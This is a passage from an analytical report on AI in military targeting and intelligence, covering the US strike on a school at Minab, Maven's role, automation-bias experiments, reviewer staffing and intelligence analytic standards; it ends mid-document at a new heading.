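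The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. The United States and Israel set this deadline themselves, since they chose when to start the war. Planners did have a military reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. That reason is much stronger for missiles or ships that could be moved than for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

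Some Central Command staff also relied too much on the AI in Maven, according to the officials. They expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies" in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

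Palantir has an obvious interest in giving this answer, but it fits what the officials described. Maven could have worked as its contract required while its users depended on it for a check that nobody had asked Palantir to build. Good validation before fielding should have exposed such a misunderstanding. Whether Maven showed users the age of the evidence behind each label would also matter, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has made that public.

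According to preliminary findings that reporters described in March, outdated data caused the strike. Later accounts also cite over-reliance on AI, but none identifies a specific model error, such as a misread image, or shows that an AI chose the school by itself. It is unclear whether Maven's software or its users recommended the site for the first day. The strike is therefore much better evidence about the danger of old data and misplaced reliance than about the accuracy of Maven's models.

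The people whose job was to look for civilians did not review the site. Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut several civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations, so restoring the nine posts alone would not have been enough.

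These teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. A reviewer who looked only at the targeting database would have found the same wrong label, but one who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of seeing the playground.

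Wes Bryant, a former senior targeting adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Turse that forces commonly use outdated imagery. But he said that the imagery and intelligence a targeting officer receives are "just the start", and that the officer should not attack based only on another agency's label. If he is right, the failure at Minab was partly a failure of ordinary targeting practice and could have happened without AI.

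The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a military target, and called this failure worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not legally binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party in the war to have committed war crimes.

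In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. There is a strong case that a better check was feasible, since the changes were visible in commercial satellite images and the school operated openly. Whether anyone committed a crime also depends on what particular people knew and decided, and the unpublished inquiry presumably has the best evidence on that.

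### Which checks could have caught it

Most of the useful checks belonged before the campaign, when they would have added nothing to the time for any decision during the war.

| Failure | Check that could have caught it | When it belonged |
|---|---|---|
| The site kept its old military classification | A scheduled review of each record against recent evidence | Before the campaign |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected system | A link that marks the target record as doubtful until somebody resolves the note | Before the campaign |
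| Planners relied on old imagery | A maximum age for images behind a planned target, and a last look before launch | Before the campaign and within the targeting cycle |
| Staff had too little time to finalise targets | A rule that moves unchecked targets to a later day | Within the targeting cycle |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | A map of schools, hospitals and homes near every planned target | Before the campaign, with updates within the cycle |
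| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | A written statement of what the software does not check, and a named person who checks it | Before fielding, then within the targeting cycle |

The staffing cuts made the early checks much harder. Suppose comparing one record with a recent image and a map of civilian buildings takes 30 minutes. Checking a list of 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours. Ten people could finish in 50 hours each, a little over a working week, but one person would need more than 12 weeks. According to General Caine, the planning took months at least, so a team of ten would have had enough time.

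A smaller team could start with the records whose evidence is oldest and the buildings closest to homes. Image software could compare old and new pictures and flag those that differ. It might well find changes such as a new wall, a separate entrance or a football pitch. Commanders would also learn from the review which military units had moved, so it would help the campaign as well as protect civilians.

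Linking databases is difficult because agencies keep some systems apart for security, and a note may rest on a source that most targeting staff are not cleared to know about. The link could pass on only a warning that an analyst doubts the target's classification, with the name of an office to call. That warning would have been enough for somebody to question the Minab record.

Too many warnings would create a new queue, though. If 5 per cent of 1,000 planned targets had an unresolved warning and each took half an hour to settle, the staff would need 25 hours. They could manage this easily in the weeks before a war but not on the last evening. A commander who starts the war with 50 unresolved warnings has to postpone those targets or accept the risk on each one.

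Postponing a strike is also risky. If the Minab building had held anti-ship missiles, Iran might have moved or fired them by the second day. But planners can attack the parts of a base for which they have recent evidence and postpone the strike on one doubtful building. This preserves most of the surprise, and the building will probably still be there the next day.

Targets need a final check before a strike, even if reviewers checked them before the campaign. A site that was empty in January may hold displaced families by the end of February. No pilot flies over the target before a cruise missile arrives, so somebody has to examine a recent image before launch. This adds minutes to each decision, but the task is much smaller if earlier reviewers have already established what the building is.

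### Re-reviewing targets automatically

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target. The tools also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Bloomberg attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the tools had already caught some anomalies.

This seems a sensible use of AI, because software can check thousands of records against their dates, images and notes faster than staff can. For a site like the school at Minab, it might flag that the classification was years old and that later images showed a playground. But if it could read only the incorrect database, it would find no conflict. It would need access to newer images or to systems like the one that held the 2019 note.

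Catching a few errors is weak evidence that the tools work, because it doesn't show how many errors they missed. Evaluators could measure this by planting errors in 20 of 1,000 records, such as labeling a clinic as a military site. Suppose the tool flags 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 correct records. At half an hour each, staff would need about 34 hours to examine the 67 flagged records instead of 500 hours to examine all 1,000, but they would miss two wrong targets.

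The test should include the Minab record as it stood on 27 February, but passing that case would prove little because the developers built the tools after learning what had gone wrong there. Evaluators also need sites whose true use they know but the developers don't. They should include records with missing dates and mistakes repeated across several records, since real databases are likely to contain both.

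Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so evaluators should also independently check a random sample of real records that the tool has passed. If they check 299 records and find no errors, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of passed records are right, by the same calculation that applies to detector trials. An error rate of 1 per cent would still mean ten wrong targets on a list of 1,000.

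The tool's effect on staff matters as much as its own score. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 70 per cent of wrong records, and the tool catches 60 per cent. Of 20 wrong records, the reviewers alone miss six. If staff keep checking as carefully as before and the two sets of mistakes are independent, only about two or three get past both. If staff stop checking because they trust the tool, eight get through, two more than before Palantir added it. This is a serious danger because, even before these tools existed, some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven to flag stale data.

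The Pentagon could publish error rates from such tests without revealing any targets. Common Dreams reported that 25 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth asking for a plan that "identifies the specific corrective actions" the department will take. The plan should specify who reviews old records, how old the evidence for a planned target may be, and who has the authority to withdraw a target after a warning. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, but that does not replace the daily work of the nine people its team lost.

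Publishing the inquiry's report would help outsiders judge whether the new tools address the right failures. Lawmakers have referred to reports that investigators submitted it in April (Egypt Independent, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. On 20 October Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026). A House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could therefore put off that deadline for as long as it calls the investigation unfinished.

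## How much human reviewers catch at high speed

When tests and record checks miss an error, the officer who approves the target is usually the last person who can stop it. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but an approval proves only that somebody accepted the recommendation. Whether the officer could have recognised a bad recommendation depends on their working conditions.

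### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends a strike on a warehouse, and a major must decide whether to approve it. She needs enough time to open the evidence and think about it, and she needs some evidence that does not come from the software. If the screen shows only the label "ammunition store" and the image it is based on, she can confirm that the image shows a large building but not what is inside. She might learn that from a recent report by another source.

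A reviewer has to know both the subject and the tool, including what ammunition stores look like from above and where the model tends to fail. She also needs the authority to reject, which depends partly on how much trouble a rejection causes her. If she has to write a page to justify each rejection and nothing to justify an approval, she will probably learn to approve.

Reviewers need time, expertise and other sources of information, and more of one rarely makes up for the absence of another. An extra hour is almost useless to a reviewer who has nothing else to look at, and even an expert with excellent sources can do little in ten seconds.

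### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The software had mistaken the planes for enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames the accidents partly on failures in the automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe. It describes a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

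Kane and Chaudhry write that this largely automatic mode conditioned operators to trust the output unconditionally. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had no way to question the system's sensor data when its assumptions no longer held.

The crews therefore lacked independent information as well as time. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has a strong reason to fire and little time to call anyone. A second operator at the same console would have seen the same false track. A live feed of friendly flights from another headquarters might have helped more. Friendly aircraft presumably far outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq, so even a low rate of misclassification could produce a large share of the alarms.

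Crews can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Training crews simply to distrust automation might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have made a mistake like this more likely.

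Kane and Chaudhry use the Patriot case as a warning about language models, because Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task and decades of testing. The comparison is less exact on time, since staff planning a strike on a building usually have far longer to decide than a missile crew under attack. They can lose that advantage by taking on too many targets.

### How many people a fast pace requires

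The number of reviewers a headquarters needs follows from the pace and the length of each review:

reviewers needed = recommendations per hour × hours per review

At 1,000 recommendations an hour, the pace that Army leaders set as an ambition for Maven, the formula gives these numbers.

| Time per review | Reviewers at work at once | Staff for three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 6 | about 17 |
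| 72 seconds | 20 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | about 83 | 250 |
| 10 minutes | about 167 | 500 |

These are minimums, enough only if recommendations arrive evenly and nobody takes a break, asks a colleague or waits for a document to load. If an analyst and a lawyer each need five minutes per recommendation, the headquarters needs 83 analysts and 83 lawyers.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who spend five minutes on each and catch 80 per cent of the errors would miss 20, while reviewers who spend 20 seconds and catch 30 per cent would miss 70. The slower pace would take 77 more people and prevent 50 wrong approvals an hour. These catch rates are only illustrative, but before choosing a pace a commander needs to know the real error rate, the catch rate at each pace and the number of reviewers required.

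The headquarters could also keep its six reviewers and give them five minutes for each recommendation. They would review 72 recommendations an hour, of which about seven would be wrong. If they caught 80 per cent of those, one or two errors an hour would get through instead of 70. The other 928 recommendations would wait, and some of the targets might move or attack in the meantime.

### What the Lavender reports describe

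The best-known account of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flags people as suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry summarise an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza. Officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to approve an attack on each person.

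The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. In a 2024 public reply, it said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, AI tools do not change the principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force in Israeli operations.

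Kahn and colleagues think the report that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders had agreed to accept before an attack. If so, the main remedy would be a stricter standard, because even a slow reviewer will approve weak cases if the standard is low.

The military's reply and the original report could both be partly true. A commander may personally make every final decision while relying on a review that took 20 seconds, and an order to examine targets independently does not show how long anyone spent examining them. Records of review times and rejection rates would resolve much of the disagreement.

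If the 10 per cent estimate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Forty reviewers could complete the longer review in two working weeks, so a staff shortage would not fully explain reviews as short as those +972 describes.

But five minutes may be far too little to establish whether someone is a militant. If a proper check took two hours, the same 40 people would need most of a year to get through the list. A force in that position probably couldn't review every name on a long list carefully within a short campaign.

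### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

Automation bias can mean acting on a machine's wrong advice or missing a danger that the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would improve the decision. Experiments with soldiers have found less automation bias than many accounts of "rubber-stamping" suggest, though the conditions were mostly easier than in a targeting cell.

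Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

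People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more. The figures include changes for the better, so they do not measure automation bias directly.

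Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all AI trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

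Even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why they did better than the civilians, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than guessing between two options. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but they may have differed from the civilians in other ways that the survey did not measure.

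The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion the much larger problem. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed. It is based on 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier AI trials that 236 cadets would have produced.

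*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments on a close replica of a targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that he and his co-authors found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

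This is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to a machine, though Shereshevsky himself warns against relying too much on a single study. Participants who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes may be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike, so their lower approval rate does not show how many errors they would catch.

An Australian experiment tested whether wrong AI-style labels changed decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot at a person who might be a threat. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and others had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions.

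The cadets apparently relied on what they saw. They could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, so they had the independent information that the Patriot crews lacked. An officer looking at a warehouse roof has much less information and may rely more on the label. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He asked them to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems whose features he varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a gap of less than half a point on the five-point scale the officers used. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control.

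These preferences seem sensible, but the officers were rating descriptions. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes the question as one of officers' willingness to partner with AI on the battlefield. An officer who says precision matters can still fail to notice, late in a shift, that a recommendation is wrong.

None of these experiments used a language model. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer too much to articulate recommendations with exact coordinates. That seems plausible, since reviewers can see that a wrong aircraft label doesn't match the picture beside it, but a wrong paragraph can include believable reasons for its conclusion. This concern needs to be tested by giving officers written advice with known errors and letting them look up the sources.

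### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most of these studies also differ from a working headquarters in how often the advice is wrong. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, although the organisers did not tell participants this. In real use, people may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the argument about reliable systems that Pfaff takes from Zerilli and colleagues. Pfaff adds that attention may fade when people only monitor a display, and that skills they no longer practise may be hard to recover.

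A better model can therefore reduce the errors that get past reviewers by less than its test score suggests, or not at all. Suppose developers halve the wrong recommendations from 100 to 50 per 1,000, but the reviewers check less carefully and their catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The number of errors that get through then rises from 20 to 25. If the catch rate had fallen only to 70 per cent, 15 would get through, fewer than before. Testing the model without its reviewers cannot show which of these outcomes will occur.

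It also matters whether reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven analysts first see an image with a yellow box already on it. Asking analysts to judge a sample of images before the box appears would probably keep their judgement more independent, and would show how often they agree with the model unprompted. But they would lose the time the box saves on that sample, because they would have to search the whole image.

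### When explanations help

Designers often propose that a system should explain its recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* found that participants' willingness to approve a strike differed depending on whether it was based on AI or human intelligence, but that additional information removed this difference. It also reports that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

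A higher approval rate is an improvement only if people approve more of the right recommendations without approving more of the wrong ones. The invented results below, for 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations, illustrate this.

| What the reviewer sees | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 8 | 12% |
| A persuasive explanation | 75 | 15 | 17% |
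| Evidence the reviewer can check | 75 | 4 | 5% |

Approvals rise in both of the last two rows. An evaluator who measured only trust or acceptance would rate the persuasive explanation as more successful, even though it nearly doubles the number of wrong approvals.

An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can compare it with something outside the model. "This building resembles known ammunition stores" mostly repeats the label. A reviewer who reads "An analyst saw crates here in 2012, and the latest image is from last week" learns that the evidence about the building's use is old and where to look next. At Minab, a note like that beside the old classification might have led somebody to open a newer image.

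Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A reviewer with only 20 seconds may notice that there is an explanation, not read it, and still become more confident.

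Displayed uncertainty has similar limits. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the organisers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. Trained users evidently pay attention to such statements, but the organisers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. In service, giving more weight to a system described as extensively tested would be sensible only if the description were true.

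Horowitz and Kahn found that people with low general trust in AI largely ignored the same information that people with higher trust responded to. A confidence score may therefore fail to reassure the sceptics it is meant for. A display could instead show test results for the conditions at hand, such as "in tests over forest, this model missed 40 of 100 vehicles". A reviewer can respond to that by sending another sensor.

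### What training can do

Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, describes an eight-hour hands-on course for soldiers who will operate Maven. The Army was still developing the course in March 2026. Senior instructors were to standardise it, and it would focus on practical use and on helping commanders make better-informed decisions faster. The Command and General Staff College also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers.

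Eight hours is probably enough to learn the screens and the workflow. It is much less likely to teach someone when the models fail in snow, how to question a stale record or what a confidence score means. Stenson's announcement does not mention automation bias. If the finding about beginners applies here, a short, enthusiastic introduction could make some soldiers rely on Maven more than they should.

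That is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not give anyone a course. The Army could test it cheaply by having instructors give each soldier 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong, before and after the course. If soldiers became faster but caught fewer of the wrong ones, the course would need to spend more time on failures. A repeat test six months later would show whether the skill had lasted.

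Staff should do some of the practice without the software. This would help preserve the skills that Pfaff expects to erode, which staff would also need if the network failed. It would take a few hours of training time, which is easier to find in peacetime.

### Test errors and second reviewers

A headquarters can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the material they check. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, argues that testers should evaluate people and machines as one system, in the setting where they will work. Kane and Chaudhry similarly call for experiments that measure how closely operators examine recommendations at the pace of real operations.

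Suppose a supervisor adds 50 false recommendations to an exercise and the reviewers catch 35. Their estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 81 per cent. The supervisor can repeat the exercise at double the pace to see how far the rate falls. The measured rates would then replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation.

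Test errors may also keep reviewers alert. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 12 an hour, spending five minutes on each, would encounter an error about once every 83 hours of work. Adding one test error to every 50 recommendations would give the reviewer an error to find about every four hours.

During live operations, the software would have to keep every test item off the strike list, even if a reviewer approved it. A fault in that safeguard could kill people, so it is much safer to run most of the tests in exercises or on copies of past work. As with errors planted in target records, the test items should be as hard to spot as real ones.

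ARLIS recommends gathering information from fielded software without disturbing the operator. Logs could show how long reviewers keep each recommendation open, whether they look at a second source and how often they reject one. If a reviewer approves 500 recommendations in a row after ten seconds each, a supervisor should check a sample, although the recommendations may have been unusually good.

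Adding a second reviewer can help if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70 per cent of errors, nine in 100 get past both. But two people who look at the same screen will often miss the same things. For example, neither can tell from an old image that a school has since opened.

The formula can make hurried reviews look more efficient than they are. If five people each spend 20 seconds on a recommendation and each independently catches 30 per cent of errors, about 17 of 100 errors get through. A single five-minute reviewer does slightly worse, missing 20, and at 1,000 recommendations an hour the five-person method needs only 28 people instead of 83. In practice, an error that takes a phone call to discover will get past all five. And if any of the five can reject a target, and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, the headquarters loses about 23 per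 cent of its good targets.

A second reviewer is most useful when they have information or expertise the first lacks, such as a civilian-protection specialist with a map of schools. It also helps if the second reviewer does not see the first one's answer. Otherwise the second review adds another approval but little independent judgement.

### Setting the pace by the number of reviewers

A headquarters that cannot hire 83 reviewers can still review the most important recommendations carefully. Suppose the staff receive 1,000 objects an hour, dismiss 950 after 20 seconds each, and spend five minutes on each of the 50 they may attack. The dismissals take about 5.3 hours of work and the longer reviews about 4.2, so ten reviewers could handle both.

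Under this arrangement, the staff accept the risk of hurried mistakes when the result would be a missed target, and take more time when a mistake could kill the wrong people. It works only if few objects reach the careful stage. If the software marks 500 as worth attacking, the staff need about 45 people or a slower pace. Missing a target such as a missile launcher can also be dangerous, so the staff should check a sample of the dismissed objects too.

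Commanders could set a maximum number of approvals per reviewer per hour and let further targets wait in a queue, with the most urgent at the front. A reviewer who needs longer should be able to take it without asking permission. Commanders should not be able to waive the limit whenever the queue is long, because that is when reviewers need it most.

Shereshevsky's argument for restraint would apply even if reviewers caught every error. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. In his illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A campaign could therefore become far more destructive without a single unlawful strike.

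Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules on proportionality for strikes that use such software. One version would presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another would allow harmful strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets would be hard to define and that a defender might respond by placing more forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software. Such a rule would reduce the number of strikes that need a long review, but someone would still have to take the time to estimate the civilian harm from each strike.

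## Standards for AI-assisted intelligence analysis

Commanders who approve strikes and ministers who decide whether to send troops rely on intelligence reports whose sources they usually cannot check. Analysts therefore follow written standards for showing what they know and how they know it. Most of these standards predate today's language models, which can write a report that appears to meet them even when the evidence is missing.

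### How a judgment earns confidence

In the United States, an analyst who wants to tell a commander that an enemy brigade will probably move to the border on Thursday must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

The analyst first describes the sources, including their access, possible bias, age and any risk of deception. The analyst must then separate information, assumptions and judgments in the report. "An informant saw fuel arrive" is information, "the brigade cannot move without fuel" is an assumption, and "the brigade will probably move" is a judgment.

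For the likelihood of an event, analysts choose from fixed terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood, and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a 50 per cent chance of a coup in a closed country, but with low confidence, because one new report could greatly change the estimate. ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing them. But it doesn't define high or low confidence, so two agencies can use the words differently.

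The analyst also has to consider plausible alternatives, such as a military exercise, and name signs that would change the judgment. For example, field hospitals near the border would make an attack more likely. The report must explain any change from the agency's earlier view. Each agency runs a programme to evaluate its reports against the standards.

British standards are similar. They grew out of Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which found that several key judgments had not reflected the limits of the evidence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, describes the standards. Analysis must be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Analysts express likelihood with a Probability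 Yardstick and the strength of the evidence with an Analytical Confidence Rating.

Both countries treat timeliness as part of quality, so a careful report that arrives too late for the commander to use falls short. The study adds that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, because people cannot read all the available material. This argument justifies using AI to find material, but not leaving the interpretation to a model.

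### One report from collection to review

An invented example shows how a report can gradually become more certain without any new evidence.

| Step | Text | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted message | "A driver says the brigade may move on Thursday if the fuel comes." | |
| Machine translation | "The brigade may move on Thursday if the fuel comes." | The reader no longer knows it is hearsay |
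| Summary | "The brigade plans to move on Thursday." | The doubt and the condition have gone |
| Draft report | "Three sources indicate an 87 per cent chance that the brigade will move on Thursday." | One source counted three times, and a number nobody calculated |

**Collection.** Software can transcribe thousands of calls and pick out those that mention the brigade, but it may keep finding more of what it was built to find. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching one haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. Analysts can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of what the software rejected.

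A machine can translate in seconds what might take a linguist an hour, but it can lose caveats, which are often carried by small words or endings. Turkish verbs, for example, can take an ending that marks hearsay, and an English translation that omits it can still read naturally. A linguist needs to retranslate only the passages that support the main judgment.

**Search.** A search tool may find three reports of the move in three agencies' files, all from the same driver. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the brigade is going to move as if it is not. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent. If the reports are independent, two raise it to 90 per cent and three to 96. If all three repeat the driver, the probability is still 75 per cent, and an analyst who counts them separately will call the move "almost certain" when it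 is only "likely".

Models save analysts a lot of reading when they summarize reports, but an analyst may paste in only the body of a report, so the model cannot take into account the notes on its origin and limits. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor points out that the analyst knows what is missing but the reviewer does not. His company, Legion Intelligence, has a commercial interest because it sells AI to intelligence agencies, but the problem is real. Agencies could avoid much of it by keeping the source notes attached to the text.

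A model can produce a first draft in a minute, but the draft may include believable citations to reports that do not exist. If a draft has 30 citations and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. The analyst could start with the six that support the main judgment, which would take 24 minutes. The analyst should also delete any percentage that nobody can explain.

**Review.** Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Software should be good at checking form, such as whether a draft uses the approved terms or mixes confidence with likelihood. But the false sentence about the three sources would pass such a check if "87 per cent chance" were changed to "very likely", and a reviewer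 would have to open the original message to find the error.

Caveats can be lost at each stage of producing an intelligence report. If translation, summary, drafting and editing each preserve 95 per cent of them, nearly one in five will be lost before the report reaches its reader.

### What a model's score means

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If analysts give 100 separate judgments an 80 per cent chance each, about 80 should prove correct. The number would usually fall between 72 and 88 by chance alone, so 76 would not suggest poor calibration. If only 60 proved correct, the analysts were overconfident, and readers should treat the analysts' next "80 per cent" as closer to 60.

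One failed forecast is very weak evidence about calibration, because analysts who say "80 per cent" expect to be wrong in 20 of every 100 cases. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If brigades move in 80 of 100 similar cases, an analyst who says "80 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the commander which 20 will stay. A better analyst would give some brigades a 95 per cent chance of moving and others 20 per cent, and be calibrated for both groups.

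A model's score is often uncalibrated, so it can't be read as the probability that the model is right. Suppose an image model labels an object "missile launcher" with a score of 0.90. To estimate how often such labels are correct, evaluators could collect 200 launcher detections with scores near 0.90 and check each one. If 140 are launchers, a score of 0.90 means about a 70 per cent chance that the object is a launcher in those conditions, and a lower chance in places where launchers are rarer.

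Even the corrected figure applies only to the object, while the commander wants to know whether the enemy will fire this week. Suppose the enemy fires within a week half the time when a launcher is at this site, and one time in ten when there is none. The probability is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

In the American terms, an attack is "unlikely". An analyst who copied the 0.90 into the report would have called it "very likely".

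Percentages in a language model's answers need even more care, because there may be no calculation behind them. Evaluators can test them in the same way, by comparing the model's forecasts with the outcomes on questions that later had clear answers. Analysts should not pass on such a percentage until someone has tested the model on that kind of question.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying these technical measures for ministers. Analysts would reduce a model's error rates and training history to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would influence both the likelihood term and the confidence statement in the report. Busy readers need something this short, but a single rating can hide that a model works in desert but fails in forest. Letting it influence both statements also risks mixing likelihood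 with confidence, which the standards are meant to keep separate.

### How agencies approve models

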